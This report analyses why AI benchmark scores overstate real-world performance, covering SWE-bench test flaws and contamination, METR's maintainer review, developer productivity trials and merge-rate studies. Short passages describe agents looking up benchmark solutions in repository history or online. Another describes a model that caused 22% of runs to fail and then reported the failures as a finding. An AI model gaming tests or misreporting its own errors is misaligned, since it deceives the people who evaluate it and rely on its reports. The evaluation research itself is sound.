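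The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the issue properly. Claude Opus 4 wrote working but poor-quality code for many issues where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best Claude models but wrote noticeably worse code by the maintainers' standards.

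METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing changes reviewed | Time horizon, automated grader | Time horizon, maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
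| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These numbers are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate. The difference between the last two columns is too large to be an artifact of the method, but ranking the models by the last column would not mean much.

### What the study can't settle

METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the maintainer comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A developer who can tell an agent to follow the project's conventions might get an acceptable change a few minutes later, so a rejection here could mean anything from an afternoon of wasted work to one extra message. METR suggests that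 a future study compare how long people and agents take to reach a finished change.

The merging was also hypothetical, so the maintainers would have faced no consequences for accepting a bad change. The study used one benchmark and one scaffold, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing, and METR's five models are too few to establish a trend. The gap widened in METR's data, where the maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

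It's also unclear how large the gap would be for bigger code changes. The human fixes in this sample changed about 17 lines on average. METR (2025) earlier compared test results with its own staff's reviews on 18 harder issues from two projects, where the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare their gaps directly.

### Wrong code that passes the tests

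Several teams have audited the tests themselves, and their findings differ because they examined different samples. Teams that rechecked passing code found tests that were too weak, which raises scores. OpenAI started with tasks its model often failed and mostly found tests that were too strict, which lowers scores.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. They first had a language model write tests for lines of code that the human fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write deliberately faulty versions of the fix, and whenever one passed all the tests, they added a test to catch it.

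The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing changes from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The top agent went from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, so weak tests distort the rankings as well as the scores. In a sample of 100 rejected changes, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

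In one task from the web framework Django, for example, the code passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five AI-written changes left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail with a password stored as a number.

Some maintainers would consider that a bug, and others might never encounter such a password. Stronger tests are an imperfect reference standard because they reject code that behaves differently from the human fix, even when the difference isn't an error. Yu and colleagues found that their first version of the new tests was too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the share of rejected changes would have been 15.2%.

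Wang, Pradel and Liu, in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), used a tool called PatchDiff to look for inputs on which the AI's change and the human fix behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts. Three systems produced 877 changes that passed the benchmark's tests, but 68 of them failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' available tests. PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 behaved differently from the human fix, including 215 that those tests hadn't caught. People then examined 77 of the differing changes and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

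If the 77 are typical of the 215, the share of passing changes that were wrong is at least

(68 + 215 × 22/77) / 877 ≈ 15%

and if all the undecided cases were wrong too, it is

(68 + 215 × 73/77) / 877 ≈ 31%.

The 19.8% figure from Yu and colleagues falls within this range, even though they used a different method and mostly different agents. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about one in five passing changes from agents up to the end of 2025 is wrong.

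This also gives a rough explanation of METR's result. If a fifth of the passing changes in that study were wrong, they would account for about 11 of the 24 points (0.198 × 57.6). The other 13 points would be code that worked but wasn't good enough to merge. This split is only a guess, because the agents were different, but it suggests that better tests alone would close about half of the gap.

### Correct code that fails the tests

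OpenAI selected its 138 tasks by running its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and keeping those that o3 didn't consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every flaw they reported. The percentages OpenAI gives correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
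| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In a task from the code checker Pylint, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that calls its function anything else fails. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three separate issues and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one.

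These 82 tasks had all passed the 2024 screening, in which three developers reviewed each one. They make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated was faulty, and OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, so better models had almost no room left to score higher.

METR's study seems to conflict with this finding. When its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the grader, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues (3.7%). The two results are compatible because a test that rejects some correct solutions can still be right to reject bad ones, and some of the failed changes came from weaker models that got ordinary tasks wrong. The sample also wasn't random, and with 27 issues the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. Correcting for valid changes that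 the grader had rejected barely changed METR's main result.

Correcting for both kinds of flaw can bring a score back close to its published value. The top agent in the study by Yu and colleagues originally scored 78.8%, but solved 311 of the 500 tasks (62.2%) under the stronger tests. If none of those 311 were among OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, its score on the other 418 tasks would be 74.4%. If some were, the corrected score would be lower. The published score is roughly right in the best case, but only because two large errors nearly cancel, and they may not cancel for another model.

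### Fixes recalled from memory

SWE-bench's issues and their solutions have been on the public internet for years, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the answers, and it tested this in a 2026 audit. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit memorised details from another model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash). A separate model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much of the answer.

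All three models reproduced details of some tasks that could only have come from training. Given part of one issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that the human programmer had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file that contained it. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the task's description and the exact fix.

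This is convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so it doesn't show how many points contamination adds. GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible may indicate the size of the effect. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a reference to Django adding this parameter in about version 4.1. If it solved all 31 tasks with the help of such memorized details, they added 6.2 points to its score. For comparison, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months.

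That calculation gives an upper limit for those 31 tasks, because a good programmer can sometimes guess a missing requirement from the surrounding code. It also shows how contamination and overly strict tests interact. A test that requires an unstated name fails a correct solution that uses another name, but passes one memorized from training, so the flawed tasks favour whichever model saw the most of the benchmark in training.

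An agent can also look up the answer during the test, because a copy of a project normally contains its full history, including the later human fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access.

OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

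OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes it as a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. In OpenAI's checks for contamination, no model could reproduce a complete fix from the benchmark from memory.

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, using an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be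 higher.

The broken tasks can't all have lowered scores. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests could explain at most about 30 of these passes by the agents' count (4.1% of all tasks, according to OpenAI) or 69 by the engineers' (9.4%). That leaves at least 26 or 36 tasks that the model passed despite overly strict tests or a missing or misleading description. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it.

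OpenAI probably underestimated the number of weak tests. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a weak test produces few failures. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, all of which at least one agent had solved. Agents' scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified, so Pro's harder tasks evidently didn't come with better tests. The drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller, because the sample excluded tasks that no agent had solved.

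### Maintainers' standards and 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's review with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each.

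The maintainers wrote down in advance what they would require but didn't review the agents' code themselves. A combination of tests, automatic checks and language models checked the code against those requirements. Some requirements are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer wouldn't merge a change that failed one, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

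Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June 2026. Cognition reports the scores for three overlapping sets of tasks, and subtracting one set from the next gives approximate scores for each third of the tasks.

| Set | Score | Tasks added to the previous set | Approximate score on the added tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 hardest tasks | 13.4% | 50 | 13% |
| 100 hardest tasks | 34.3% | 50 | 55% |
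| All 150 tasks | 51.8% | 50 | 87% |

A strong 2026 model met these maintainers' standards on most of the easier tasks but rarely on the hardest. A vendor could quote 13% or 52% for the same model, depending on the point it wanted to make.

In one task, the agent had to replace every warning in a program with a call to a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so an ordinary output test would have passed. The maintainer had made this a blocker because the lines of a warning would go to different places if anyone later changed where the new function sends its text.

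These scores can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed, because the tasks are different and much harder, and there is no human baseline like METR's 68%. Some of the maintainers who wrote the rules might well have accepted a change that broke one of them. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the field and keeps the tasks private, which protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. It has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a zero to any run where the agent looked up the solution online. Cognition's public leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

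*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects on GitHub merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, whereas METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. GitHub's real merge decisions are not directly comparable with METR's reviews, because people on GitHub choose which jobs to give an agent and can have it revise the code before anyone decides whether to merge it.

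## Coding assistants in daily use: accepted changes, defects and time saved

Programmers who use a coding assistant at work accept some of its code, repair some and discard the rest, and nobody checks the results against known correct answers. Researchers therefore have to estimate how often the code is wrong from indirect signs, such as rejected changes, later repairs, security flaws and the time the work took.

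### What can be observed in real projects

| Sign | Errors it misses | What it counts that may not be an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers reject a change | Faults in changes that nobody reviewed closely | Duplicates, abandoned requests, features the project doesn't want |
| Maintainers revert a change (remove it after merging) | Faults that nobody notices or that someone repairs instead | Good code that arrived at a bad time |
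| Someone later edits the code | Faults that nobody has found yet | Ordinary maintenance and new requirements |
| A scanner finds a security flaw | Flaws the scanner has no rule for | Warnings about code that no attacker can reach |
| The work takes longer | Every error the programmer overlooks | Extra care, or waiting for the software |

Rejections are easy to count but hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which most rejected pull requests from agents were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or builds or tests failed. A failing build is usually the agent's fault, but a duplicate may contain good code. Reverts are also hard to interpret, because engineers sometimes merge a reverted change again. Epoch AI needed a rule for these "relands" in its analysis of OpenAI's Codex repository.

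Time is the broadest measure because it includes the work of checking and fixing every error the programmer notices. It is also what most employers care about and the subject of the best-known vendor claim in this field.

### GitHub's experiment and METR's trial

GitHub sells the coding assistant Copilot. In 2022, researchers from GitHub, Microsoft and MIT recruited 95 professional programmers, randomly gave about half of them Copilot, and asked everyone to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

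In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

| | GitHub | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | One small program, from scratch | Real tasks in large existing projects |
| Unit of randomisation | Programmer | Task |
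| Change in time with AI | −56% | +19% |
| 95% confidence interval | −89% to −21% | +2% to +39% |
| What participants believed | About 35% more productive | 20% less time |

The choice of task probably explains much of the difference. GitHub's programmers wrote a web server from scratch, so there was no existing code to break and the model had many published examples to imitate. Their program counted as finished when it passed an automated test suite, without having to satisfy a reviewer. METR's developers already knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help, and the projects had high standards. These developers accepted less than 44% of the code that the AI generated. For someone doing work like Denicola's, GitHub's figure would have predicted a speedup where there was a slowdown.

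Programmers' own estimates were unreliable in both experiments. METR's developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. GitHub's participants erred in the other direction, underestimating the saving. These errors are a reason for caution about METR's May survey (2026), in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial's results.

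### Why METR had to change its design

Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

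METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the trial. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20.

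Holding back tasks can greatly change the time saving a trial measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, six take 9 hours each and four take 2 hours each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Some developers in METR's late 2025 productivity experiment were less likely to finish tasks for which METR had banned AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran agents in the background while they did something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 20% speed-up, but its author deliberately used values that favoured large effects.

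Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost. The objection is fair, because the interval includes zero and the estimate comes from only ten developers. Continuing to quote the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools would be equally wrong. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

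METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to include, but the tasks may not resemble developers' real work, which was the main weakness of GitHub's experiment. Randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to work entirely without it.

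### Acceptance rates by agent and task

Public repositories contain far more data than any trial. *VeeReview* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents in 116,211 repositories, which many researchers now sample. The kind of task makes a large difference to how many of these requests succeed, as *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found:

| Type of task | Share merged |
| --- | --- |
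| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

The same study found that projects merged 77.9% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 68.0% of those by GitHub's Copilot. Different mixes of tasks could produce a gap of this size by themselves. If two agents were equally good at each kind of task and had the merge rates above, projects would merge 78.9% of requests from an agent that submitted 80% documentation and 20% features, but 69.3% from an agent with the opposite mix.

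*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also put Codex ahead, with an average acceptance rate of 83%, but gave Copilot only 45%. The two studies probably selected or averaged the pull requests differently. Because results for the same product can differ by 23 points, an acceptance rate is of little use without a description of the sample.

Bug fixes, which are closest to the tasks in SWE-bench, do worse than most other work. *VeeReview* cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed. Some were rejected for faults in the code, but others were irrelevant or failed because of problems with the agent's provider, so fixes that were both wrong and rejected made up less than 46.41% of the total. The share of merged fixes that were wrong is unknown.

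### Comparing agents with people

People's pull requests also fail, so agents' merge rates should be compared with people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects merged 76.8% of 31,268 requests by agents and 82.8% of 6,135 by people. However, the agents had done more documentation and testing, and the people more work on build systems and chores. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reported merge rates of 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for people. Maintainers merged most requests in both groups without asking for revisions.

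These gaps of 6 or 7 points are much smaller than the 24-point gap in METR's maintainer review, partly because programmers on GitHub choose the agents' tasks and can throw away the worst attempts.

The gap is much larger in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compared 1,059 agent requests with 953 human requests handled by the same maintainers. The last row below follows from the other three.

| | Agents | People |
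| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone other than the author approved the request | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall (calculated) | 41% | 80% |

Most of this 39-point gap exists because people merged many requests that nobody else had approved, not because of how reviewers judged the code. In 88% of those cases the author merged the request, which an agent usually can't do. If unapproved human requests had been merged only 12% of the time, the human rate would have been about 23 points lower. The remaining 16 points come from the difference in approvals.

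Approval may depend on whether a human or an agent submits the request. In the crewAI project, reviewers approved 31 of 283 agent requests (11%) and 205 of 284 human ones (72%). At least once, a bot's request to delete code stalled awaiting approval, although the project merged the same deletion from a human author. METR's maintainer review is better evidence about quality because the maintainers weren't told who had written each change.

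A merge doesn't prove that a person examined the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71.08% of agents' pull requests, but other AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of those. About 30% of all the requests had a recorded review by a person (71.08% × 42.37%). Maintainers sometimes read code without leaving a comment, so the share that a person read is higher. When one model writes a change and another approves it, both may miss the same fault.

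### Security flaws in published code

Fu, Liang and colleagues (*ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, 2025) searched public GitHub projects for code that programmers had labelled as the work of Copilot or one of two similar assistants. They found 733 snippets, which had already passed whatever checks the programmers applied. Scanning tools and manual review revealed security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. Common faults included predictable random numbers, which can make a password or key guessable, and web pages that would run an attacker's script.

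The programmers had published the code with these flaws in it, so their own review hadn't removed them. That makes the study more relevant to deployment than tests that scan a model's first answer to a request for risky code. But it had no comparable sample of human code, so it can't show that the assistants made the projects less safe. Programmers who label AI code may also differ from those who don't, and some of the projects were probably exercises that nobody will attack. Assistants then mostly completed a few lines at a time, so the percentages don't apply to current agents.

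Copilot's chat feature fixed up to 55.5% of the problems when given the scanner's warnings. A company that runs the same scanners before merging any code would have a lower rate of detectable flaws than this sample.

### More merged code at OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI looked for signs of faster work in the public repository where OpenAI's engineers develop Codex, their coding agent. It analysed 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread it over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

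| Quarter | Days of work by a contributor | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column is a sign that AI was doing much of the work. The 2.0% in the first row represents only two days, but the rise from 0.7% to 8.2% over the next three quarters is too large to be due to chance.

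The level is much less certain than the trend. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were double the estimates, a quarter of the days in the last row would exceed 24 hours instead of 8.2%. A constant error of this kind wouldn't create a trend, and the share of days above 12 hours rose too. But if agents now write longer code for the same job, the models may have overestimated the hours for later changes.

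Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. Suppose an agent writes a test dashboard that would take 30 hours by hand. An engineer without AI might have spent two hours on a spreadsheet, so the saving is closer to two hours than to 30, plus any value the dashboard adds over the spreadsheet. The analysis also counts merged code without checking whether it worked.

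Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used economic models to convert this into a gain in researchers' total output, and every model gave more than a doubling. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. One is that each line is as good and as concise as before, which a count of merged lines can't establish.

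### Coding has improved faster than judgement

By late 2026, coding agents were far better than the ones in METR's 2025 trial. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and is easiest to apply when a program can check the answers.

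METR also added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that the models were weaker on those that required judgement. METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are part of why capabilities are getting harder to measure, because experts have to judge each answer and may disagree.

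Epoch AI found the same division when it tested models on its own work. In its October test, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. All of the work would still have needed revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

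Newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met it, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

For small, well-specified jobs, the gap between benchmark results and performance in use has closed in at least one case. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch staff now partly automate that step. The evidence for coding suggests the same trend, but less directly, because neither METR's time horizons nor the Codex data measure how often merged code turns out to be wrong. A high benchmark score is still a poor predictor of performance in research planning, design and other work with no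 agreed answer.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough measure of the change, because agents are tested on the same freelance projects each time and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The projects include web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, video and audio. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best agent's success rate at 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the index was released. Some of the gain came from better scaffolding rather than better models.

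Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models' real performance is rising while the gap between it and benchmarks widens. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends would predict. The predicted length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The exact multiples mean little, because the predictions are extrapolated from benchmark scores and the companies' staff chose which work to give the models. But even if extrapolation and selection had inflated the multiples tenfold, the predicted length would still be three or four times the actual one.

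## Which evaluation choices produce the gap

In most of the seven cases, the independent tests differed from the developer's in several ways at once, so comparing their figures doesn't show which change caused the gap. The table gives one published and one independent figure for each case. The fourth column lists which of the four terms (reporting, inputs, measure and use) changed.

| Case | Published figure | Independent figure | What changed | Source of the independent figure |
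| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | Whisper: average WER of 12.8% on 13 test sets | Whisper: invented text in 1.4% of segments | Inputs and measure | Real speech recorded for research, tested offline |
| AI medical scribes | Hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences | Hallucinations in 11.5% of draft notes | Everything, including the product | Real use |
| Translation | Microsoft, Chinese to English: no significant difference from people | Microsoft, English to Chinese: clinically impactful errors in 52% of sections | Everything, including the product | Real documents, tested offline |
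| Diabetic eye screening | IDx-DR: sensitivity of 87.2% | Seven unnamed algorithms: sensitivity of 51.0% to 85.9% | Everything, including the product | Real photographs, tested offline |
| Radiology | Transpara: more than 90% of cancers rated intermediate or high risk | Transpara: 92%, or 80% if the mark had to be in the right place | Inputs, then measure | Real mammograms, tested offline |
| Coding agents | About 58% of attempts passed the tests | About 33% were good enough to merge | Measure | Real past issues, reviewed offline |
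| Coding assistants | Copilot: 56% less time | Early 2025 tools: 19% more time | Everything, including the product | Real work in a randomised trial |

Two of the independent figures come from real use and five from real material tested offline. None comes from a simulation, unlike Ontario's procurement test of scribes. No row gives the share of final outputs that were still wrong after people checked them, which is what matters most to a patient or customer. The physicians who found hallucinations in 11.5% of notes rated unedited drafts, and METR's trial with developers measured time instead of errors.

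The scribe figures aren't directly comparable because one is a rate per note and the other a rate per sentence. The per-note rate is nearly eight times as high, but at the per-sentence rate, as many as 26% of 20-sentence notes could contain a hallucination, so the published per-sentence figure could be the worse one. The physicians probably missed some hallucinations too, so the two figures can't show which product was more accurate.

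### Comparisons that change one thing

A few tests kept nearly everything the same and changed a single choice.

| Choice that changed | Measurement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers instead of automated tests | Acceptable code from five models | 57.6% | 33.4% |
| Stronger automated tests | Score of the top coding agent | 78.8% | 62.2% |
| Mark must be in the right place | Cancers Transpara detected | 92% | 80% |
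| Ungradable photographs included | MONA's sensitivity | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Whole documents instead of sections | Azure's Chinese translations with an impactful error | 52% | 88.2% |
| Raters see whole documents instead of sentences | Raters preferring Microsoft's translation for adequacy | 50% | 37% |
| Lenient instead of strict instructions | Proposed scribe errors that a reviewing model confirmed | 9.3% | 79.0% |

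*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* is the clearest of these, because METR kept the issues and the agents' code the same and changed only the grader, from automated tests to project maintainers. METR also paid maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which gave them a reason not to reject code carelessly.

Comparing text standardisation methods in speech recognition isolates the effect of an evaluation choice equally well, because only the scoring differs. The choice of method changed average error rates by at most about 2 points for speakers with aphasia, but by far more on some of the datasets OpenAI used.

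These comparisons show that each choice can matter, but not how much it usually does. For example, among the eight English eye-screening products, MONA lost the most sensitivity when researchers included ungradable photographs, while EyeArt lost only 0.4 points.

The headline comparisons for scribes, translation, eye screening and coding assistants can't separate the causes of the gap. GitHub's and METR's experiments with programmers differed in the tasks, the programmers, the assistants and the rule for when a task was finished, so METR's 19% slowdown doesn't measure how far GitHub's figure was wrong. Researchers could separate four differences by changing them one at a time, which takes five measurements, including the published figure and the final one. Measuring every combination would take 16, but it would also show whether one change increases the effect of another.

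### Selecting, excluding and enriching the inputs

The choice of inputs can change a score substantially even when every test case is valid. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, in three versions drawn from the same pool of candidate images. Crowd workers had picked out the images that showed a given type of object, and the versions differed in how many workers had to agree on an image. The researchers removed any incorrect images by hand.

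| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy from the original benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the original benchmark's levels of agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point difference between the top and bottom rows was about as large as the difference between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding the very oldest designs. Those classifiers are now outdated, but the experiment is still among the best evidence that a seemingly minor decision about which cases to keep can matter as much as years of technical progress.

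Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose the difficulty of the test cases follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A system with skill s gets a case of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system's accuracy on the whole set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If σ = 1, a system that is 95% accurate when μ = 0 falls to about 90% when μ rises to 0.5, so its error rate roughly doubles. A weaker system that starts at 80% falls to about 69%. This larger drop fits the finding that older image classifiers lost more accuracy on the new images than newer ones did, although Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

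Developers who leave out unreadable photographs or failed runs usually raise their scores, because the cases they leave out tend to be hard, as the eye-screening studies show best. Testers should keep every case that a customer would give the product, and report separately how many the product rejected. If they have to exclude some, they can at least calculate the largest possible effect, as Epoch AI did for the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks it leaves out. Excluding those tasks could overstate a model's score by at most 3.2 points (16/500), if the model solved every other task and none of these. The real effect is almost certainly much smaller, since at least one model run had already solved 11 of the 16.

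Adding extra disease cases to a test set raises the positive predictive value, as the chest X-ray examples showed. This enrichment doesn't change sensitivity by itself, but sensitivity will also look too high if the added cases are more advanced than those in a clinic. Many researchers would have too few cases without enrichment, so they should keep using it but report sensitivity for each stage of disease. Buyers should recalculate the positive predictive value for their own patients.

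### Deciding what counts as an error

An imperfect reference standard can bias a score in either direction. SWE-bench's tests accept some wrong code and reject some correct code. The Sheffield study of lung cancer software left out about 12 confirmed cancers that nobody could see on the X-ray. Counting them as missed lowers the highest sensitivity among the products from 78% to 67% (56/84) and the radiologists' from 60% to 51%. The higher figures are a fair measure of how well the software or a radiologist reads an X-ray, but a patient who wants to know whether a clear result rules out cancer needs the lower ones.

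No standard will be perfect, so testers should measure how good theirs is. METR did this by having the maintainers review human-written code too. Without that baseline, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points instead of 24.

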